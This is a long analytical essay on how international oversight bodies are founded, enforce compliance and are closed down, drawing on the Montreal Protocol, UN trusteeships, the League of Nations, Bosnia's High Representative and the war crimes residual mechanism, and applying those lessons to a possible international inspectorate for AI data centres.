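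The rule covered only the return of the sanctions. Council members still have to agree on a chair for the committee that oversees them, and the committee's panel of experts needs members. In 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), and on 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 members supported. The committee had not met in the year since its revival, as Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* notes. Russia and China, Iran's main friends, maintain that the sanctions lapsed in October 2025 and do not consider themselves bound by them.

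Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea with a veto in 2024. A group of governments then set up its own monitoring team outside the UN, and Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a similar team as an option for Iran. Such a team can publish its findings, but the accused government can easily dismiss them as its opponents' work. A treaty that makes penalties automatic should also make the appointment of monitors automatic.

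### The ozone treaty's procedure

Under the Montreal Protocol, the body that finds a breach also controls much of what the offender could lose. A party that doubts another's compliance writes to the secretariat with supporting evidence. The secretariat then has two weeks to send the complaint to the government concerned, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998). The secretariat can also raise a case based on the yearly figures, and a government can report itself.

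The Implementation Committee, ten governments that the parties elect for two years at a time, then looks for an amicable solution. If a country has used too much of a substance, the committee typically works out an action plan with its government that sets a limit in tonnes for each year until the country complies again. All the parties adopt the plan at their annual meeting. They treat the government as a member in good standing while it keeps to the plan, so a developing country can keep receiving money from the Protocol's fund. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has only three entries: help, cautions, and the suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade and access to funding.

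Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it warned that it could not stop making CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. The parties tied foreign aid to its progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. They could do this over Russia's objection because no party to the Protocol has a veto, whereas Russia could have blocked any such measure in the Security Council. Russia closed its CFC factories with foreign money around the end of 2000, almost five years late.

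Most cases are far less dramatic. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that the committee had made more than 1,000 numbered recommendations by 2025. In number 1,075, the committee told Armenia that the country had not sent enough information to justify changing its baseline. The ozone layer is recovering, and the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* reports projections that it will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

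The procedure was only partly responsible for compliance, since cheap substitutes made the rules easier to obey. It suits governments that fall short because they lack money, equipment or good records, but it might do little against one hiding a weapon. The threat was still serious, because a country that lost its trade rights could no longer buy chemicals that its refrigerators needed, whereas North Korea lost a little technical aid.

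### Is a warning enough?

North Korea is the obvious evidence for the view that oversight without enforcement is useless. Inspectors caught it in breach in 1992, the IAEA's Board reported it within a year, and it built the bomb anyway. Rost draws a similar lesson from Iran, where the IAEA identified breaches but the consequences took decades. Fischer argued in 1997 that if North Korea had carried on with relative impunity, governments might have doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention could be enforced either.

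The usual reply is that inspectors only have to warn governments early enough for them to act. The North Korean case supports this reply too. In 1992 North Korea was building a reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The 1994 deal stopped the work, and the reactor was still unfinished when the freeze collapsed eight years later. American satellites had found the suspect buildings without the IAEA's help, but the inspectors' measurements gave governments without satellites evidence they could accept that North Korea's declaration was false.

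Critics in the United States objected at the time that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, and that other countries would copy it. Fischer thought the deal worthwhile if it really ended the weapons programme. It didn't, so the deal is better judged by how long it delayed the programme. Those plants produced no new plutonium for eight years, which probably justified the deal.

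Governments decide how to respond to a warning, however, and their response may be worse than doing nothing. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the day after the Board's finding. Israel had its own reasons, and the finding may not have caused the attack. But the bombing and Iran's reaction to it left the inspectors unable to say where the uranium was. When governments enforce a rule by force, they can destroy the only means of checking whether the force worked.

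A warning is more useful when the harm takes longer to become permanent. When Russia went on making CFCs for almost five years too long, the ozone layer recovered a little later than it might have, and the parties had time to negotiate, pay and threaten. Once a state has a nuclear weapon, or someone has released a pathogen, there is much less left to negotiate. A body overseeing dangers like these needs penalties that start on a fixed date unless its members vote to stop them, because it cannot count on anyone to act in time.

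## Closing a body down

An overseer loses its power to impose penalties and its right of entry when its authority ends, so its founding treaty has to specify how that happens. Governments can end the supervision of a single case, the work of a whole body, or the body's legal existence. The UN Trusteeship Council's supervision of Palau, the last trust territory, ended on 1 October 1994, and the Council suspended its work a month later. It still exists in law, and its members still elect a president.

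### How trusteeship agreements ended

Only one of the eleven trusteeship agreements, Italy's for Somaliland, had an end date. It was to expire ten years after the General Assembly approved it in December 1950, and Somalia became independent five months before the agreement was due to expire. For the other territories, the administering authority usually proposed ending the trusteeship, the inhabitants voted or their elected leaders agreed, and the Assembly gave its approval. For the American-run Pacific Islands, the Security Council gave the approval instead.

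Several agreements ended after a plebiscite, a direct vote on the territory's future, with UN observers present.

| Territory and date | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland, May 1956 | Union with the Gold Coast, or continued trusteeship | 58% for union |
| Northern British Cameroons, November 1959 | Join Nigeria, or decide later | 62% to decide later |
| Northern British Cameroons, February 1961 | Join Nigeria or Cameroon | 60% for Nigeria |
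| Southern British Cameroons, February 1961 | Join Nigeria or Cameroon | 70% for Cameroon |
| Palau, November 1993 | Accept or reject free association with the United States | 68% to accept |

How the votes were counted mattered as much as the vote itself. In British Togoland the Assembly treated the territory as one unit, although most voters in two southern districts, Ho and Kpandu, had opposed union. In the British Cameroons it counted the north and south separately, which divided the territory.

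Neither of the 1961 plebiscites in the British Cameroons offered separate independence. The south joined a federation with the former French territory, and in 1972 Cameroon replaced the federation with a unitary state. Separatists in the former British south have fought the government since 2017. The war has many causes, but from October 1961 no international body was responsible for checking whether Cameroon kept to the terms of the union.

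Cameroon argued that Britain had governed Northern Cameroons as part of Nigeria, in breach of the trusteeship agreement, and that this had influenced the vote. It took Britain to the International Court of Justice on 30 May 1961, two days before the agreement for the territory ended. In 1963 the Court decided, by ten votes to five, that it could not rule on the complaint because the agreement no longer existed and a judgment would have had no practical effect.

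The American trusteeship agreement took the longest to end. The United States had divided the Pacific Islands into four parts. Three had new arrangements in force by 1986, but the Security Council did not end the agreement for them until December 1990. According to the United Nations, the Soviet Union called the division a "policy of dismemberment and annexation" and insisted that only the Security Council could end the agreement. Other members replied that the islanders had chosen the division.

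The fourth part, Palau, had a constitution that required a 75% vote to admit nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered ships. The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so its compact of free association with Palau also needed 75%. The compact fell short six times. In 1992 voters lowered the requirement to a simple majority, and the compact passed the following year.

Opponents went to court. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Official Records* (1994) show that Palau's courts had rejected most of their claims by May 1994, but that a federal court in Hawaii had set a trial for February 1995. The United States nevertheless asked the Trusteeship Council to support ending the trusteeship agreement. The Council heard petitioners on 24 May, and the next day it declared in a resolution that the United States had "satisfactorily discharged its obligations". The Dag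 Hammarskjöld Library's *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1995) lists the United States, whose administration the Council supervised, among the resolution's five sponsors. The agreement ended four months before the trial date.

### Claims left behind

When a trusteeship agreement ended, the Council usually dropped any petitions it had not yet examined. The Council dropped 1,948 general petitions and the 95 specific ones after French Cameroons became independent on 1 January 1960. According to the United Nations, it dropped another 24 specific petitions when French Togoland became independent that April.

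Independence had resolved many of the general petitions, since they were about the territory's political future, but it did nothing for people who wanted compensation for a burned house or release from prison. Many of the petitioners from French Cameroons also supported a party that the new government was still fighting, with French help, so they could hardly expect a better hearing at home.

The Council handled Ruanda-Urundi a little better. As independence approached in 1962, it passed the territory's petitions to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions, though the committee had no special procedure for them.

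The largest claim that remained after a trusteeship ended came from Nauru. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had mined the island's phosphate for fertilizer, and by 1967 they had exhausted about a third of the phosphate land, leaving bare coral pinnacles that nobody could farm or build on. Nauru's leaders asked the three governments to restore the land. The governments refused, and the Assembly ended the trusteeship agreement in January 1968 without settling the matter.

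Nauru sued Australia at the International Court in 1989. Australia argued that the end of the trusteeship had also ended any claim under it. In 1992 the Court rejected this argument and, by nine votes to four, allowed the case to proceed. It noted that in 1967 everyone involved knew that the Nauruans and the administering authority still disagreed about the land, so the Assembly's resolution could not have released Australia from the claim. The two governments settled in August 1993, before the Court decided who was right. Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, nearly half of it spread over twenty years.

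Nauru probably did better than Cameroon partly because it wanted its land restored or paid for, which a court could still order, while Cameroon had asked only for a declaration that Britain had broken the agreement. Nauru's leaders had also put their objection on the UN's record before the agreement ended. Before closing a case, an overseer should give everyone with a grievance the chance to put it on record, and should list the open claims in the closing decision.

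### Dormant but not abolished

The Trusteeship Council reduced its committees and drafting groups as territories left the trusteeship system. In 1961 India proposed closing the Standing Committee on Petitions. Australia thought it too optimistic to expect so few petitions that the Council could handle them all itself. The Council put off electing new committee members and closed the committee the following year. It also cut the groups that drafted its yearly conclusions from four members to two.

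Australia's caution had some merit. Petitions had almost stopped, but from 1989 to 1994 the Council examined 212, all from the Pacific Islands. By then it mostly took note of them and referred the petitioners to what its members had said in the debate. A committee is easy to close when it has little work, but the rules should let members revive it when the work returns.

In May 1994 the Trusteeship Council's new president, Hubert Legal of France, promised to show that bodies created by the UN Charter could adjust "to their real tasks". The next day the members dropped the requirement to meet every year. The Council now meets when it or its president decides, or when the General Assembly, the Security Council or a majority of its own members asks, according to the United Nations' *Election of the President and the Vice-President*.

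The Council probably became dormant instead of being abolished mainly for legal reasons. Its five remaining members could change their own rules with one resolution, but abolishing it would require a Charter amendment ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (Kirgis 2005, *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*). That means 129 of today's 193 members, many of which would need parliamentary approval. Dormancy cost very little and kept the Council available to those who wanted to give it a new task.

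World leaders agreed in 2005 that the Trusteeship Council should be abolished. The UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) says that "we should delete Chapter XIII", the part of the Charter that sets it up, because the Council "no longer meets and has no remaining functions". The next paragraph uses firmer wording for the Charter's references to "enemy States", which the leaders "resolve to delete". Chapter XIII and those references are still in the Charter.

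The Council still meets, but only to elect officers. Its last working meeting, on 1 November 1994, was its 1,706th. On 12 December 2025 its president, James Kariuki of Britain, opened the 1,720th, according to a United Nations transcript. Members had chosen Kariuki and a vice-president from France by acclamation at the previous election. The Council has held only 14 short meetings in 31 years, which does no harm because it has no territories left to oversee.

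### When the League closed first

The League of Nations Assembly met for the last time in April 1946 and dissolved the organisation while one of its cases was still open. South Africa had told the Assembly that it wanted to annex South West Africa, which it held under a League mandate. The other mandates were becoming independent, moving into the new trusteeship system or, like Palestine, awaiting a decision by the great powers.

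China proposed that governments holding mandates should report to the UN until the Trusteeship Council could begin work. The Assembly instead passed a weaker resolution, which noted that these governments intended to keep ruling under the terms of the mandates until they agreed on other arrangements with the UN, but named no new supervisor.

Governments knew how to transfer a closing body's duties properly, as they did with the League of Nations' work on narcotics. In December 1946 they signed a protocol that moved the League's duties under the drug treaties to the UN. The Permanent Central Opium Board went on collecting drug statistics until a new board replaced it in 1968.

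South Africa asked the UN to let it annex South West Africa, and the General Assembly refused. South Africa then sent one report on the territory and stopped. The Assembly asked the International Court for an opinion, and in 1950 the Court advised, by twelve votes to two, that South Africa still had to send reports and petitions, now to the UN. The majority reasoned that the inhabitants still needed international supervision of South Africa's rule after the League of Nations was dissolved, and that South Africa could not keep its rights under the mandate while denying its duties. The two dissenting judges thought that South Africa had agreed to supervision only by the League.

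The dissenters' reading of what South Africa had signed was reasonable, which is why a transfer clause would have been so valuable. The Court's opinion was only advisory, and South Africa ignored it. The Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. In 1971 the Court agreed, by thirteen votes to two, and confirmed that the power to supervise had passed to the UN. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, 44 years after the League closed.

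A better clause would have prevented four years of argument over whether anyone was entitled to ask for a report and denied South Africa a respectable legal excuse, though it would not have made South Africa leave.

### Bosnia's conditions

The 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, created the office of High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The holder can impose laws and dismiss elected officials. A group of governments and organisations called the Peace Implementation Council supervises the office, and its Steering Board chooses the High Representative.

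In 2006 the Steering Board planned to close the office by the middle of 2007, but it then postponed the closure. In 2008 it replaced the date with conditions, which Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the UN Security Council, describes as the "5+2 agenda". The five objectives cover the division of state property, the division of military property, the status of the Brčko district, public finances and the rule of law. The two further conditions are that Bosnia sign an agreement with the European Union, which it did in 2008, and that the Steering Board itself judge the situation favourable.

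For a task like this, tying closure to conditions works better than setting a date, because politicians can simply wait for a date to arrive. But the people who most want the office closed can keep it open by blocking those conditions. Leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb part of Bosnia, call for its closure, yet they claim much of the state property that must be divided to meet one of the objectives. Even if Bosnia met all five objectives, the Steering Board could keep the office open by declining to judge the situation favourable.

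In May 2026 the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned after almost five years. His office, the OHR (2026), said that he had hoped to complete the agenda and close the office before leaving, but that critical reforms remained. Schmidt cited "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to BSS, Bangladesh's news agency. The United States wants to keep the post for now and have the next holder hand power to Bosnian institutions, while Russia wants the office closed at once.

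On 30 June the Steering Board made the deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative and promised to choose a new High Representative by 14 July. *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (European Western Balkans, 2026) reports that the United States backed an Italian diplomat and European governments a French one. The Board missed its deadline and had still not reached agreement on 9 October, according to a Bosnian newspaper article, *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (Šajinović, 2026). Šajinović doubts that any new High Representative would have real power without joint backing.

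An office can lose influence without anyone deciding to close it. Bosnia's overseer still has its full legal powers, but its sponsors disagree about whether it should use them.

### The court that could not agree to close

The UN's war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia closed in 2015 and 2017. In 2010, the Security Council had already created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which it described as a "small, temporary and efficient structure", to finish the remaining cases and look after prisoners, witnesses and records.

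Much of that work is done. Prosecutors have accounted for every fugitive. The mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, told the Security Council in December 2025 that staff numbers had fallen by about 70% in six years. The remaining work is harder to finish. According to the United Nations, the mechanism still protects some 3,200 victims and witnesses and supervises 40 convicted people. Somebody has to decide whether a prisoner may leave prison early, and national courts might treat similar prisoners differently.

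Gatti Santana has proposed giving the UN's own staff responsibility for the archives and for helping national prosecutors, and cutting the mechanism's staff by nearly 90%. Judges would still decide on release and witness protection. In February 2026 the mechanism's auditors found that it had no clear strategy for finishing its work, which risked keeping it open "beyond what is justified", according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

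States also disagree about who should keep a closed tribunal's records. Rwanda wants the records of the Rwandan tribunal as part of the survivors' history. Tanzania, which hosted the tribunal, says they are already in a neutral place with modern facilities. Serbia has offered to keep records of the Yugoslav tribunal, while Croatia and Bosnia question how open some of the possible hosts would be, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears*, a reprinted UN News story. The records also name protected witnesses, so the choice of host affects living people.

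Russia, with some support from China, has pressed for years for a date to close the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals. In December 2025 Russia argued that keeping the mechanism was absurd because it had no trials left. Most other members of the Security Council thought a fixed date would endanger its remaining work. The Council could not agree on a resolution by 30 June 2026, when the chief prosecutor's term ran out, and talks continued into late July (Latif 2026, *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*).

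Russia then announced that the mechanism had ceased to exist on 1 July. Newsbeast's *Σύγκρουση στον ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, describes a letter of 28 July in which nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and the United States, replied. They pointed to the 2010 resolution, under which the mechanism continues for two years after each review "unless the Council decides otherwise". They argued that the mechanism continued because the Council had reviewed its work and had not decided to close it. The UN Secretary-General took the same view and reappointed the judges.

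The nine have the stronger argument, since the resolution does not say that a review must end in agreement. But they had a weaker answer about the prosecutor, whose term expired. The drafters had protected the institution against deadlock but not the prosecutor, one of its main officers.

### Writing the end into the treaty

A closing clause needs a test that members can check, and the best tests are counts. In 2023, OPCW inspectors confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, so that part of the work could stop while inspections of chemical plants went on. Closing clauses should avoid wording like Bosnia's final condition, that a board finds the situation favourable. For a body that watches over something permanent, such as the ozone layer, the test can apply to individual duties rather than the whole body. For instance, a country with several years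 of clean inspections might get fewer visits until it commits a breach.

The treaty should also specify who decides whether the test has been met. The supervised government can supply evidence, but it should not vote on its own release from supervision, as the United States did over Palau. A two-thirds majority of the other members seems about right. A simple majority might close a case because it had become inconvenient, and requiring unanimity would give every member a veto.

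Before a body closes, its members should name who will take over its remaining responsibilities and records. Pending complaints should go to a specific committee or court that must answer them, and people should have perhaps two more years to file claims about conduct before the closure. The members should choose a host for the records while the body still has staff to move them. An inspection body should separate the names of informants and the commercial secrets of companies it has visited from its public files, and its successor should accept the same duty of secrecy.

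A review date is the easiest clause to write, but it can do damage if the treaty doesn't say what happens when the reviewers disagree. If a body continues unless members vote to close it, as the residual mechanism does, a member with a veto can keep it open indefinitely. If it closes unless members vote to renew it, a member with a veto can close it, as Russia did in 2024 with the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

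Whether a function continues or expires by default should depend on whether ending it too soon or keeping it too long would do more harm. Witness protection, the handling of unanswered claims and inspections of dangerous sites should continue by default, because people could be harmed within weeks if these lapsed. Offices, building leases and special projects should expire by default, so that those who want to keep spending must justify it. Senior officers should stay in post until their successors arrive, so that a dispute over an appointment cannot close the body by accident.

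## Legal foundations: treaty, Assembly resolution, Security Council decision or Charter amendment

Governments can found an international body by treaty, General Assembly resolution, Security Council decision or Charter amendment. These routes differ in which governments must agree and which are bound. A clause on closure, access or penalties binds only the governments bound by the body's founding document.

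| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Example, and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Each state that joins | Only those states | IAEA: under four years from proposal to entry into force |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of members voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Nobody, except that all UN members share the cost | Scientific panel on AI: 17 months from decision to first members |
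| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Every UN member | Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal: three months |
| Charter amendment | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | Every UN member | Larger Security Council: 20 months |

### A new treaty

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to plan international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953. The United States drafted a statute with seven other governments, and in 1956 a group of twelve, including the Soviet Union and India, revised it. *Atoms for Peace*, a law review article, reports that 82 states then spent more than a month on the text and that 70 signed it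 on 26 October 1956.

The IAEA's founding treaty needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), 20 states had ratified by 19 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them. The other four ratified on 29 July, and the treaty took effect that day.

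This clause is worth copying because the agency needed most of the countries that had the technology to start, but no single one of them could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests instead required ratification by all 44 states on a list, and it is still not in force.

In 1957, the IAEA could check only the material and equipment it had supplied and whatever else governments asked it to check, so joining did not by itself open a state's reactors to inspection. The founding treaty also required the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States". Most states accepted full inspection later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and a separate agreement that each made with the agency. Members have amended the founding treaty three times, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page, each time changing the article on who sits on the Board.

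### A General Assembly resolution

Article 22 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to create "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". Governments used this power to set up a scientific panel on AI. They decided to create it in September 2024, and that November the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead talks on its terms, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote in August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

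The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States and Paraguay voted against the Assembly's approval of the panel's 40 members (AP, 2026). An American diplomat said that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" (Inquirer). The objection had no legal effect because no government has a veto in the Assembly.

The panel was easy to found, and its powers are limited. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it summarises existing research in one "non-prescriptive" report a year and does not cover military matters. No government or company has to give it anything. The Secretary-General has to staff it from existing resources, and donors can add money if they do so publicly.

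The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel during a review at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The resolution does not specify what happens if members cannot agree. A similar gap left governments arguing over whether the UN's war crimes mechanism still existed.

### A Security Council decision

In February 1993, while fighting continued in the former Yugoslavia, the Security Council decided that there should be a tribunal for war crimes committed there. The Secretary-General advised against creating it by treaty, because a treaty would take too long and the states that mattered most might never ratify it. The Council created the tribunal on 25 May by a unanimous vote under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it impose measures on all UN members once it has found a threat to peace. Every government therefore had to hand over suspects on the tribunal's order,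 whether or not it had wanted a tribunal.

The Security Council's legal basis for creating the Yugoslavia tribunal was not obvious. Article 41, in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, mentions measures such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations, but not courts. The first defendant to stand trial, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges rejected this argument because the article only gives examples. They were ruling on whether their own court was lawful, but Tadić could not have taken the question to any other UN court.

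A binding order alone did not secure compliance. Serbia sheltered suspects for years, and the Security Council imposed no penalty when the tribunal's presidents reported this. American aid and the prospect of European Union membership worked better. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, the day before a conference of aid donors. The last fugitive was caught only in 2011.

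A Security Council decision is quick and binds every state, but a permanent member can use its veto to shield itself or an ally, as it can with sanctions. This is a serious defect for overseeing AI, because an inspectorate would most need to cover the United States and China, which both have vetoes.

### An amendment to the Charter

UN members have amended the Charter only three times. The amendments took effect in 1965, 1968 and 1973, and each changed the number of seats or required votes in a UN organ. The first shows that a permanent member's initial opposition need not block an amendment. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Among the permanent members, China voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five had ratified by the end of August 1965. Dozens of newly independent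 states wanted the seats, and a permanent member that held out would have had to justify its refusal to them.

The UN Charter has not been amended in decades, and even the uncontroversial deletions that world leaders agreed on in 2005 have not been made. An amendment would, however, bind every UN member, including those that voted against it and never ratified it, which a separate treaty cannot do.

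### Powers that nobody wrote down

Drafters cannot foresee everything a body will need to do, so courts sometimes have to decide whether it has a power that its founding instrument does not mention. The International Court of Justice first dealt with this question for the UN after members of an extremist group killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim damages from a state when a UN agent was hurt, a power the Charter did not mention.

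In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN has implied powers, which are not expressly stated in its Charter but come to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". One of the Court's reasons was that the UN could hardly function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every international claim.

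The next case arose after the Secretary-General dismissed several American UN staff during the hunt for communists in the early 1950s. A tribunal created by the Assembly awarded them compensation, which the United States did not want the UN to pay. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court found that the Assembly could create the tribunal even though the Charter does not mention one. The UN is immune from suit in national courts, so its employees would otherwise have had no court to hear their claims.

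Some governments accepted this but argued that an implied power extends only to what is absolutely essential. They said the Assembly could have made the tribunal's judgments open to review and had no need to bind itself. The Court replied that the Assembly alone could decide the tribunal's form. According to the text on WorldCourts, a case-law database, the Assembly could abolish the tribunal or change its rules, but it had to pay awards already made. An organ created by the Assembly can therefore be independent of it. An oversight body needs this independence because its findings would be worth little if a majority could rewrite them.

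In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice considered peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo, for which France and the Soviet Union, among others, refused to pay. By nine votes to five, it held that the costs were expenses of the UN, which the Assembly could divide among the members. The Court also set out a rule that favours new bodies. If the UN does something that appears suited to one of its stated purposes, the Court presumes that it has acted within its powers. The UN has no procedure for striking down a resolution, so each organ initially decides whether it has the authority to act.

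France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay after the opinion, and the Assembly conducted most of its 1964–65 session without formal votes to avoid having to suspend their voting rights.

These three opinions concern the UN's agents, staff and budget, and the Court did not find an implied power to give orders to a government in any of them. They therefore do not prove that international bodies can grow into whatever role the world needs, although they are often cited for that claim.

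The WHO's Assembly asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It explained that, unlike states, which have general powers, an international organization has only those that serve the purposes its members gave it. The Court called this limit the "principle of speciality".

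The International Court of Justice found that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat victims, but did not need to know whether an attack was lawful, because the injuries would be the same either way. The last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution, to take "all necessary action" to attain its objective, did not give it the power to ask. The Court added that disarmament belonged to the UN itself, and that a specialized agency such as the WHO could not take over another body's work. The WHO's members had approved the question by a proper vote, but a vote cannot supply a power that the organization lacks. The UN General Assembly had asked a similar question about nuclear weapons, and the Court answered that one on the same day.

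The opinion shows the risk of giving a new task to an old agency instead of founding a new body. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, could probably study how AI affects telephone networks, but it would have a weak legal case for inspecting AI models for biological risks. Founders of a new body can describe its purpose broadly and let courts imply minor powers, such as hiring a laboratory or buying satellite images. They should spell out every power that a government might resent, above all the right of entry.

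### Could the Assembly send inspectors?

If most governments want inspectors for large AI data centres but a few powerful ones refuse to negotiate a treaty, the supporters might turn to the General Assembly.

The Assembly could certainly create the inspectorate. In *Certain Expenses* the Court listed "investigation, observation and supervision" among the tasks for which the Assembly may set up subsidiary organs. If all 193 members voted, the resolution would need 97 votes, or 129 if the Assembly treated the question as important. By a two-thirds vote, the Assembly could also pay the inspectors from the UN budget. States that voted against this would still owe their share, though they might withhold it.

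The inspectors could ask governments and companies for declarations, interview engineers who had left the industry, and study satellite photographs and electricity records, but nobody would have to answer the inspectors. They could not enter a data centre without permission, because the Court held that the use of such organs "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned".

The Court relied on the history of the force that the Assembly sent to Egypt after the Suez war of 1956. The Secretary-General had told the Assembly that it could set up the force with troops from willing countries, but could not station it in any country whose government objected. Egypt agreed to admit the force but withdrew its consent in May 1967. The troops left, and war with Israel began within weeks. Consent that a government can withdraw at will is a poor basis for inspections, because the government is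 most likely to withdraw it when it has something to hide.

A body created by the General Assembly can still do useful work when a state refuses it entry. In December 2016 the Assembly voted, by 105 to 15 with 52 abstentions, to create a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. Russia had vetoed action in the Security Council, and both Russia and Syria said the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The investigators gathered documents and testimony outside Syria for use by national prosecutors. Their head first visited Damascus in December 2024, after the fall of the government that had kept them out.

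The Security Council can order a government to let inspectors in. In April 1991, it required Iraq to accept inspectors who would find and remove its banned weapons. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had no permanent member on the Council to protect it. Even so, its forces held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days that September to make the inspectors give up documents they had found.

Supporters would probably do best to found the inspectorate by resolution and then negotiate access one country at a time. The IAEA and the trusteeship system both relied on separate agreements of this kind. Each agreement would bind the government that signed it and could include a period of notice before consent ended. The inspectorate would have staff and methods ready when a reluctant government changed its mind. The weakness is that the most important data centres might be the last to open to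 inspection.

### A new task for the Trusteeship Council

Since the 1990s governments, Secretaries-General and scholars have proposed giving the Trusteeship Council a new task, which would probably need a Charter amendment. The idea has attracted far less support than enlarging the Security Council. In 1967 the Maltese diplomat Arvid Pardo called on the UN to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and Malta later proposed that the Trusteeship Council hold the global commons in trust for humanity. The UN General Assembly responded cautiously, asking governments in its *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995) to send written comments by the end of May 1996. In the *First Arvid Pardo memorial lecture*, Malta's president later regretted that several organizations dealt with the oceans but none could take decisions for the marine environment as a whole.

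The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group co-chaired by Ingvar Carlsson of Sweden and Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, made the best-known proposal in its 1995 report *Our Global Neighbourhood*. It wanted the Trusteeship Council to look after the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans beyond national waters, and to administer the treaties on them. In *Ensuring United Nations Trusteeship of the Global Commons*, Gautam, a former UN official, still finds the idea fascinating, mainly because it would bring these subjects together at the highest level.

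In July 1997, Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, suggested in his UN reform plan, *Renewing the United Nations*, that governments use the Trusteeship Council to exercise their joint trusteeship over the global environment. By 2005, according to the Atlantic Sentinel, he was recommending that they delete the Council from the Charter, and world leaders agreed. Saira Mohamed, a legal scholar, argued that year for rewriting the Council's purpose instead.

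António Guterres revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021, with a different emphasis. The Council would be a "deliberative forum" that spoke for future generations and gave advice on the commons, global public goods and global risks. Companies and civil groups would take part alongside governments.

*The Opportunity in the Storm* (Damodaran, 2025) extends the plan to AI, which it calls part of the global commons. The label fits badly because AI models run on computers inside particular countries. Damodaran makes a better point about who should take part, which is that a few companies now build the leading AI systems, whereas atomic energy was a matter for governments when they created the IAEA. Damodaran quotes a UN official who likened those companies to the permanent members of the Security Council. But under Article 86 of the Charter, only states can sit on the Trusteeship Council,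 so giving companies seats would also require an amendment.

Damodaran also wants the Council to concentrate on action and leave deliberation to the Assembly, which is nearly the reverse of what Guterres proposed. Under the Charter, the Council assists the Assembly, which can mostly only make recommendations. To act, the Council would need powers that neither body has now.

Other writers would limit the Council to its original work of supervising territories. Sumartaraja (2021), in *The United Nations Trusteeship Council and The Trusteeship System*, points out that several former trust territories have lost the ability to govern themselves. IPS's *Can the UN Trusteeship Council be an Important Part of the Solution* (2025) raises the possibility of using the Council in the Middle East. The Charter rules out trusteeship over UN member states, which excludes most failed states. Placing a non-member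 territory under trusteeship would not require an amendment, but the states directly concerned would have to agree on the terms.

### Doing without an amendment

Some supporters think the Trusteeship Council could take on the global commons under the present Charter. *On the Revival of the United Nations Trusteeship Council* (Desai, 2016) notes that the Council could start working again by changing its own rules. Such a change could allow it to resume meeting, but rules of procedure do not normally change an organ's purpose.

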